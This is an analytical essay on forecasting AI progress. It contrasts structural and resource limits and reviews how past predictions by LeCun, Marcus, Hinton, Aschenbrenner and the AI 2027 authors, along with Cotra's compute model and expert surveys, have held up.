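In the same 2022 interview, LeCun said everybody knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He argued that no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, and even "GPT-5000" would fail. About a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. OpenAI had built GPT-4 to accept pictures as well as text, so it was not quite the machine LeCun had described. By then, the interview itself was also a text that explained the example. But models also answer correctly when the object and the furniture are changed, so they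 have not just memorised his example.

By 2024 the claim had become more general. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun said most human knowledge comes from observing the world and interacting with it, not from language. That may be true, but it doesn't specify anything a text model can't do.

In 2019 Marcus published a series of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander put the same questions to a later version of GPT-3, along with similar ones of his own in case OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand. The newer model got most of them right, and he found no sign of hand correction. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus grants that developers have fixed many individual errors, but he still argues that language models have no robust model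 of how events unfold.

Other predictions of this kind failed quickly too. The researchers who released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021 thought much better scores would probably require new algorithms. The best score rose from about 5% to 50% by June 2022. In early 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get top marks on his exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got an A on one about two months later.

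### The wall

Marcus has warned of a wall since before large language models existed. In January 2018, he wrote in *Deep Learning* that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported his fear that disappointed expectations could bring another AI winter, when funding and interest collapse. Over the next five years, deep learning produced GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and investment grew enormously.

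Gary Marcus's best-known prediction of a halt is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (*Nautilus*, 2022). He gave no date, but wrote that the field might already be reaching the limits of scaling, because larger models were starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and a colleague described someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and was now dead. He also cited NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a hand-written symbolic program had beaten the best neural network by a score of 3 to 1. He took this as evidence that deep learning stumbles on anything new.

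The essay's view of reasoning has held up badly, as models have since gone from puzzles about juice to research mathematics. Its case on novelty looks weaker than it did, because language models can now work out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, although NetHack is far longer and more complicated. Models have become more truthful, but not dependably so. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. Nobody has refuted that claim, but it is narrower than the suggestion that progress was already running out.

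His predictions about particular models and years have a much better record. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts, still reason unreliably and not be AGI, and he was right on all three. For 2024 he expected seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, price wars, no reliable cure for hallucinations, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was mostly right, although the reasoning models of late 2024 were a larger advance than he expected. For 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive and that agents would be endlessly publicized but far from reliable. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the end of that year, had an 80% time horizon of about half an hour, meaning that it was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

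Marcus deserves credit for these forecasts, since some industry leaders were predicting the opposite. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. But a model can fall short of AGI even when progress is very fast. METR's 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours over the years in which Marcus's forecasts came true.

### Did pretraining stall in 2024?

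In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said Orion might be no better than existing models at programming. Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several leading companies, and quoted Sutskever as saying that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had an interest in saying so, since his new company had much less money than its rivals.

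OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its own launch figures compared the model with GPT-4o, its standard model of the time, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (difficult factual questions) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
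| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

More pretraining helped GPT-4.5, most clearly with factual knowledge. But a much smaller model that had been trained to reason beat it easily at mathematics and programming. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers within months.

The size of the disappointment was roughly what the scaling laws implied. GPT-4 had used about 64 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 reportedly used about ten times as much as GPT-4. With the slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the expected gains are

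$$6.5 \ln 64 \approx 27 \text{ points}, \qquad 6.5 \ln 10 \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

Anyone who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was therefore bound to be disappointed, even if nothing had gone wrong. (The earlier jump also owed something to better methods, which this comparison leaves out.)

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to reasoning training. Many users found it underwhelming, and Marcus considered it a vindication. Yet its time horizon was about three hours, compared with 40 minutes for o1 eight months earlier. Pretraining alone was giving smaller returns for the money, as reported in 2024, but some readers wrongly concluded that AI progress was about to halt. Developers found a cheaper way to get the next gains, and later resumed larger pretraining runs as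 well.

### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. As Marcus pointed out in Nautilus, not one radiologist had lost a job to deep learning by 2022. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he meant only image reading and got the timing wrong. Radiologists also talk to doctors, choose scans and take responsibility for the result, so software that reads images well can make them more productive without replacing them.

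Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made more precise forecasts in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to have a million H100-equivalents and use about 1 GW. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and the site using the most power in September drew just under 1 GW. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an assessment its author produced largely with Claude, calls revenue his clearest miss. He predicted that a leading company would reach $100 billion in annualised AI revenue by mid-2026, but the best figure in March was $60 billion. Reuters put Anthropic's at just over $65 billion at the end of July. If revenue doubles or triples each year, he was about five to seven months too early. His most important prediction, AGI by 2027, is still open.

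The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, have graded themselves. They found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later grading put it nearer 75%. In the scenario, AI could do the work of the best human programmers by March 2027, 23 months after publication. Stretching that period gives

$$\frac{23}{0.65} \approx 35 \text{ months}, \qquad \frac{23}{0.75} \approx 31 \text{ months}$$

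which moves the milestone to March 2028 or late 2027. That is a simple extrapolation, and it would be too late if AI speeds up its own development as the scenario assumes. Even so, being wrong by a quarter or a third is very different from being wrong by 30 years.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The most carefully specified bet on a structural claim dates from 30 December 2024. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, named ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

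- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
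- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check

A panel of judges will decide whether each task was feasible at modest cost. The suggested limit is $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. AI can therefore get credit for a task that no company attempted. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. The bet excludes robotics.

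The stakes are $20,000 from Brundage against $2,000 from Marcus. A bettor who cared only about money would take Brundage's side only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. But both men will donate their stakes whatever happens, and the winner chooses the charity, so the odds are a poor guide to what either believes.

The judges will rule after the deadline, but by November 2026 some of the tasks looked close to being achieved. The results on ARC-AGI-3 make the video-game task plausible, although commercial games are much larger. The proof-conversion task is less certain, because the bet requires all 20 conversions to be faithful, and outside mathematicians found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match the written paper. The Navier–Stokes result is the best candidate for a prize-worthy discovery, but OpenAI's staff steered the work, and the bet requires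 "little or no human involvement".

Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it manages the seven easier ones, it must also write a prize-worthy book or screenplay or make a prize-worthy discovery. If each of those three tasks has a 30% chance of success and each of the other seven has a 90% chance, all independent, AI has only about a 40% chance of completing at least eight. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also favored Marcus early on, giving him an 83% chance when 54 of them had answered.

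On the same page, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. These came from a bet Marcus offered Musk in 2022, which listed five tasks and which Marcus said he would lose if AI could do three of them by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, raised the stake, but Musk never accepted. Forecasters thus expected Marcus to win the bet he made and to be wrong on the one he had only offered, though both were meant to test for AGI. The result depends heavily on which tasks are listed and how many AI must complete.

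### Why resource claims are easier to check

Resource predictions usually include a number and a date, so their errors can be measured and there is little room for argument about the result. Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was about 50% too high. The forecasters who expected high-quality text to run out around 2024 later moved the date to 2028, and could identify which assumption had failed. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) used revenue to set the terms of their funding bet in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. One sign of a crash would be Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter before the end of 2026. In the quarter to July 2026, it was $89 billion. The parties to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) also chose a published figure, growth in US output per person.

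Structural predictions usually use a task as a test for some broader ability. LeCun's example about a table was meant to test for a model of the physical world, and Marcus's question about trophies was meant to test for more than counting. When a model later succeeds at the task, the critic can say that it was a poor test, and sometimes that is correct, as with Deep Blue. But each such retreat weakens the claim. If a model can pass every task that was supposed to require a world model, either it has one or those tasks never needed one, and in both cases the claim becomes less useful for predicting what AI will be unable to do.

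The claim can also change into one that is almost impossible to refute. In 2026 Marcus wrote that his newsletter had always held that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". A year earlier, a headline on one of his articles in Fortune's *Gary Marcus* said that "pure scaling" had failed to do so. Developers stopped relying on pure scaling in 2024, so future systems are unlikely to test the claim about pure scaling. A prediction that something will never happen, with no date attached, can be contradicted but not confirmed.

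Resource forecasters can retreat too, by moving the date each time it passes, but the old date stays on record and anyone can compare it with the new one. Structural critics' predictions would be as easy to check if they fixed the task and the date in advance. Marcus and Brundage came close to doing this. They softened the mathematics task and clarified the obituary task after mathematicians and others objected, but they published the changes long before anyone knew the result.

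### What famous cases leave out

Counting these cases would not show whether critics or optimists predicted better, because people remember predictions that look foolish afterwards. Suppose critics make 1,000 predictions and 800 turn out right. If 10% of the wrong ones become famous but only 2% of the right ones do, the famous cases will include 20 errors and 16 successes, so critics who were right 80% of the time will seem to have been right 44% of the time. The same distortion affects optimists, and Hinton's remark about radiologists is probably his best-known prediction.

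Counting every prediction equally gives too much credit to safe ones. Anyone who had predicted "no AGI this year" every year since 1956 would have an excellent record without any insight into when AGI might arrive. A correct prediction deserves more credit if informed people disagreed with it at the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids much of this by setting its questions in advance and asking everyone in a group the same ones. In its 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other subjects, gave 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated models' scores on several benchmarks, including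 MATH. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert in its newer panel still appeared to be underestimating progress substantially, judging by recent benchmark results.

This evidence that informed people have tended to underestimate AI progress is better than any collection of anecdotes. But it applies to benchmarks, which developers can train for and software can usually mark. Hospitals and law firms change more slowly, and forecasters asked about them might have overestimated the change.

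## How do forecasters weigh the two kinds of limit?

A forecast of when AI will reach some level depends on both kinds of limit, whether or not the forecaster mentions them. Resource limits are easier to include, because forecasters can put the growth rates of chips, power and money into an equation. Nobody can measure how close a method is to a structural limit, so forecasters usually estimate the probability of hitting one, add extra time for it, or leave it out.

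### A budget for transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast based on computing power in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using biology as a guide. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, it performs roughly 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP. She used these two figures and four others between them as anchors, and gave each a probability.

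Cotra's probabilities for the six anchors added up to 90%. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough, which would include a structural limit.

She then asked when somebody could afford the training run. She assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of US economic output. The computing that a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, and better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Taking 2.5 years for the last of these, progress towards an affordable run is

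$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2.5} + \frac{1}{2.5} = 1.3 \text{ doublings a year}$$

A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take about 2.6 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, the first term nearly disappears, and the next factor of ten takes about 4.2 years.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. One of her growth rates was clearly too low. She expected better methods to cut the computing needed by about a quarter each year, while Cunningham and colleagues report a threefold yearly gain for pretraining alone, which is a cut of two thirds. But neither this kind of measurement nor data on chip prices can show whether her 10% should instead be 50%, which would give a much lower chance of transformative AI this century.

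Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, objected in 2021 that the anchors are almost uninformative. He argued that a future method will probably use computing very differently from a brain, so we can't infer how much the method will need from how much the brain uses. If he is right, the uncertainty about methods is far larger than 10%, and it could make the date earlier or later.

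### Following the trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, started from METR's time horizon instead. One of its methods in April 2025 extended the trend until the horizon was long enough for an AI to do the work of the best programmers. The forecasters gave a good deal of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for all the later ones is limited:

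$$T + 0.9T + 0.81T + \cdots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.9} = 10T$$

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The forecasters justified such a curve by arguing that people have no fixed horizon. Someone who can manage a project for a year can usually manage one for two, so at some point longer tasks stop requiring new skills.

The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out that the starting horizon hardly matters on this curve. The time horizon reaches infinity in 40 months whether the AI starts out able to do one-minute tasks or one-day tasks. The date therefore comes from the assumption that doubling times shrink, which METR's data support only weakly.

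A simple trend line also has no separate term for chips or money. It assumes whatever produced past growth will continue, and a shortage changes the forecast date only if the forecaster bends the line, as Whitfill and colleagues did for computing power. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project adopted a new model that takes computing and research labour as inputs, so a shortage of chips now directly slows the progress it forecasts.

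Another of its 2025 methods tried to account for abilities that the benchmarks don't test. It estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, and then added time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work, such as handling very large programs and working without outside feedback. Adding months for each gap is sensible when developers will eventually supply the missing skill, but it works badly for a structural limit. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that some gap will never close under present AI methods, they can't express that in months, because the average delay would be infinite.

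In November 2026 the group moved its dates five months earlier, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). The column reports that the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The group's main new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier.

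Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the error is growing. He attributes the error to benchmarks, which need answers that a program can mark and so favour tidy tasks over the messy ones that fill most jobs. His data come from inside OpenAI and Google. He uses little from Anthropic because it hasn't released equally detailed figures. The two sides therefore rely largely on evidence from different companies, and both could be right about the companies they looked at.

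### Four futures without odds

Some official bodies describe several possible paths instead of choosing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described four in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does tasks that take people hours but still makes frequent mistakes and needs close direction. If progress slows, AI becomes a better assistant. If progress continues, AI can do many computer-based jobs that take people about a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work.

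Bengio and colleagues similarly write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

Comparing the scenarios helps a government that has to prepare for several of them. But without probabilities, readers can't tell whether a stall is a serious prospect or a remote one, and no outcome between the extremes can count against the forecast. The scenario labels can also be misleading. If METR's trends hold, AI will complete month-long tasks with 50% success by mid-2028 at the latest. Reliable work would take longer, but the scenario in which progress "continues" may already allow for some slowing.

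Either kind of limit could also cause a stall. The OECD's first scenario could come about because developers ran out of money or because their models never learned to correct certain errors. A policymaker would want to know which, since more power stations would help with a resource limit but not a structural one.

### What the surveys asked

In surveys, each respondent weighs the two kinds of limit privately. The most quoted survey on structural limits is in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey by the research group AI Impacts. The Forecasting Research Institute published a newer survey in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the website Metaculus continuously collects forecasts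 from anyone who wants to take part.

| Survey | Who answered | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Up to 475 people, mostly academics | Whether "scaling up current AI approaches" will yield AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 researchers published at leading AI venues | When machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
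| AI Impacts, October 2023 | The same group | When machines can fully take over every occupation | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A panel of experts | When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | When one system will pass a fixed list of tests | Median of October 2032 |

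The two AI Impacts answers, one about tasks and one about jobs, are 69 years apart, although a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Respondents may have been thinking of different things, such as laws that require a human doctor, or they may not have thought the questions through. Either way, the wording changed the answer more than any plausible disagreement about chips would. The answers also change quickly. In the previous year's survey, the median date for the question about tasks was 2060, 13 years later than in this one.

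The experts' median for AGI is about 18 years later than Metaculus's, partly because the definitions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so difficulty with a single occupation is enough to delay it. Metaculus requires a system to pass as human in a long conversation, score highly on sets of academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. The last task requires a robot, which the institute's definition does not, but Metaculus lists far fewer tasks than there are occupations. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, for which the median was August 2028.

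People can agree about the inputs and still disagree about what they mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts of power capacity for 2030. Superforecasters predicted 86 GW and the public 83 GW, both slightly less than the experts. But in their written reasons, some forecasters treated the rush to build data centres as a bubble and others did not, so two people who both predict 86 GW for 2030 may expect very different things to happen in 2031.

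### From a conditional date to a probability

The experts' median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. To get the chance that it arrives by 2050, one has to multiply:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

So these experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. Their overall median must be later than 2050, because it is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The result is approximate, because the medians come from many people and no single panellist need hold both views. A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance they put on AGI not arriving this century.

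That fifth combines the chance of a structural limit with the chances of a permanent shortage of money, a ban, a war, and a panel that never agrees on what AGI is. AI Impacts excluded some of these possibilities by telling respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption, but neither survey separates the chance that a method fails from the chance that inputs run out.

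### How far can "current approaches" stretch?

AAAI's question comes closest to being about a structural limit alone, but it is unclear how many people answered it. Respondents chose their topics. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the world). If the response rate for the AGI questions was also 31%, the 76% would represent about 112 people. The sampling error would still be only about seven percentage points, but people who choose a topic may have stronger views on it than those who skip it.

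The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a judgement on language models, but the question asked about scaling up all current approaches. Someone who had in mind a larger GPT-4 with no other changes could have answered "very unlikely" in early 2025 and been right so far, as Chollet was about pretraining alone. The same answer was a much bolder claim if the respondent counted reasoning training, software tools and memory as parts of the current approach.

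Another question in the survey has a similar problem. Nearly 62% of those who answered thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, but there is no obvious way to measure that share. When thousands of agents search for a proof and Lean checks it, neural networks do nearly all the computing, while the small symbolic program that checks the proof provides nearly all the certainty. Whether these respondents look right about mathematics therefore depends on whether the share is measured by computing or by certainty.

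Even a firm belief that scaling will fail does not imply a late date. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040. If scaling fails, she thinks there is an even chance that somebody will find the missing part by then:

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

A researcher could be among the 76% in the AAAI survey and still expect AGI by 2040. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers in early 2025 thought current methods were missing something needed for AGI, but it contains very little evidence about how long they thought filling that gap would take.

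### Two reports from Stanford

Two reports published through Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in 2026 appear to disagree about whether AI is slowing. The first takeaway in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), published in April, is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. In November, a panel of 12 experts published the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its first takeaway, as listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that the scaling paradigm "is running into data and compute constraints".

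The AI Index relies mainly on test results. Stanford HAI reports that the best models match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, and that scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Lynch (2026) adds in *Inside the AI Index* that agents' success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3%. Success on cybersecurity problems rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. The same models were still poor at telling the time, and robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks.

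The programming result is the weakest of these. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A score near 100% may therefore partly reflect memorized answers. In the index's technical chapter, Stanford HAI acknowledges growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks. Still, faulty tests are unlikely to explain simultaneous gains in mathematics, security and command-line work.

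AI100's first takeaway, in Constantin's account, is that new, high-quality data is running short and computing for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. But it does not predict a halt. The last takeaway in Smith's list is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five if the current pace continues.

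The reports are therefore compatible on the main point, because scores can rise while one way of raising them becomes more expensive. This is roughly what happened when developers moved from pretraining to reasoning in 2024. The AI Index also contains much of AI100's case. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* points to the index's passage on "peak data", which gives the familiar range of 2026 to 2032 for running out of text. Stanford HAI also finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining.

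AI100 and Stanford HAI's index disagree about computing. Stanford HAI reports that training compute has continued to rise, which is hard to reconcile with a constraint that is already limiting it. The two are compatible if "too costly" is a judgement about value. The AI100 panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", and Constantin reports its view that the economic effects don't yet appear in national statistics or companies' returns. Even so, developers can keep buying chips for some time, as long as investors pay. The evidence on chips and power supports the index for 2026, and AI100's warning is better read as a forecast about later years.

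Readers can also lose track of which kind of limit is meant. Data Stewards suggests that the data shortage may be a "structural ceiling", though the shortage is a resource limit in the sense used here.

### How much should one passed test change?

Forecasters who state a probability for a structural limit can revise it when a model passes a test that the limit was supposed to prevent. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that the present method has a ceiling below human ability at handling new problems. She thinks a model has a 20% chance of passing a certain test if the ceiling exists and a 70% chance if it doesn't. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, her new belief in the ceiling is

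$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.08}{0.50} = 16\%$$

She then learns that the developer trained the model on thousands of similar tasks. A model with a ceiling might pass after such practice, so she raises the first probability from 20% to 50%:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.20}{0.62} \approx 32\%$$

The same pass now shifts her estimate by 8 points instead of 24. Whether developers practised for ARC-AGI therefore matters a great deal, and two reasonable people can react very differently to the same score. Someone who thinks practice explains most of the result will barely change their estimate.

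Practice would also help a model that has no ceiling. If it raised that model's chance of passing from 70% to 90%, a pass would lower the belief in a ceiling to 27%, and a failure would raise it to 77%, compared with 64% for a failure without practice. So critics have better evidence of a ceiling when a model fails a test that its developer trained it for than when it fails without that training.

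A second passed test is weaker evidence if it resembles the first. If the tests were independent and neither developer had practised, another pass would lower the belief from 16% to about 5%. But two sets of coloured-grid puzzles probably share whatever shortcut made the first one easier than it looked. A quite different test, such as six months of learning on a job, would give a forecaster more information.

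These revisions affect a forecast of dates less than one might expect. Say the forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035 if there is no ceiling and a 25% chance if there is one, because somebody might find a new method in time. With a 40% belief in the ceiling, her overall chance is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 52\%$$

Her forecast rises to 56% when her belief in the ceiling falls to 32%, and to 63% when it falls to 16%. Even if the ceiling were completely refuted, her forecast would reach only 70%, and her remaining doubt would depend on resources such as chips, money and time.

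### When one limit affects the other

The 70% and the 25% both depend on the supply of computing, though the calculation above treats them as fixed. Finding a new method takes experiments. Suppose the successor to the transformer is among 100 ideas and a fair test of each takes 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 10^27. A developer that can use 10^26 FLOP a year for these tests needs ten years to try them all. If this amount triples every year, it finishes in the third year. A shortage of chips would keep a structural limit in place for longer, especially if Sutskever is wrong to think that small experiments are enough to prove a good idea.

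A new method can also relieve a shortage. The 2030 training run that Epoch AI studied would need about 6 GW of power and 820 trillion tokens. If a better method reached the same ability with a tenth of the computing, the run would need about 0.6 GW, less than the largest site was already using in September 2026. It would also need about 260 trillion tokens, slightly below the central estimate of what the web can supply. Developers would probably use the saved computing to train a more capable model, and would face the same shortages again at a higher level of ability.

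Because of these links, a forecaster can't just multiply the two chances of success. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that inputs will last until 2035 and a 60% chance that the present method can reach AGI with them. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 42%. If instead investors would withdraw only if the models turned out to lack something important, money would run out only in cases where the method was going to fail anyway, and the chance would be 60%.

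The link can also work the other way, because a successful method may attract so many users that they take the chips and electricity needed for the next training run. If shortages occurred only when the method worked, the chance that both hold would fall to 30%. The forecaster's two original estimates are the same in all three cases, so she has to decide what would cause a shortage before she can combine them.
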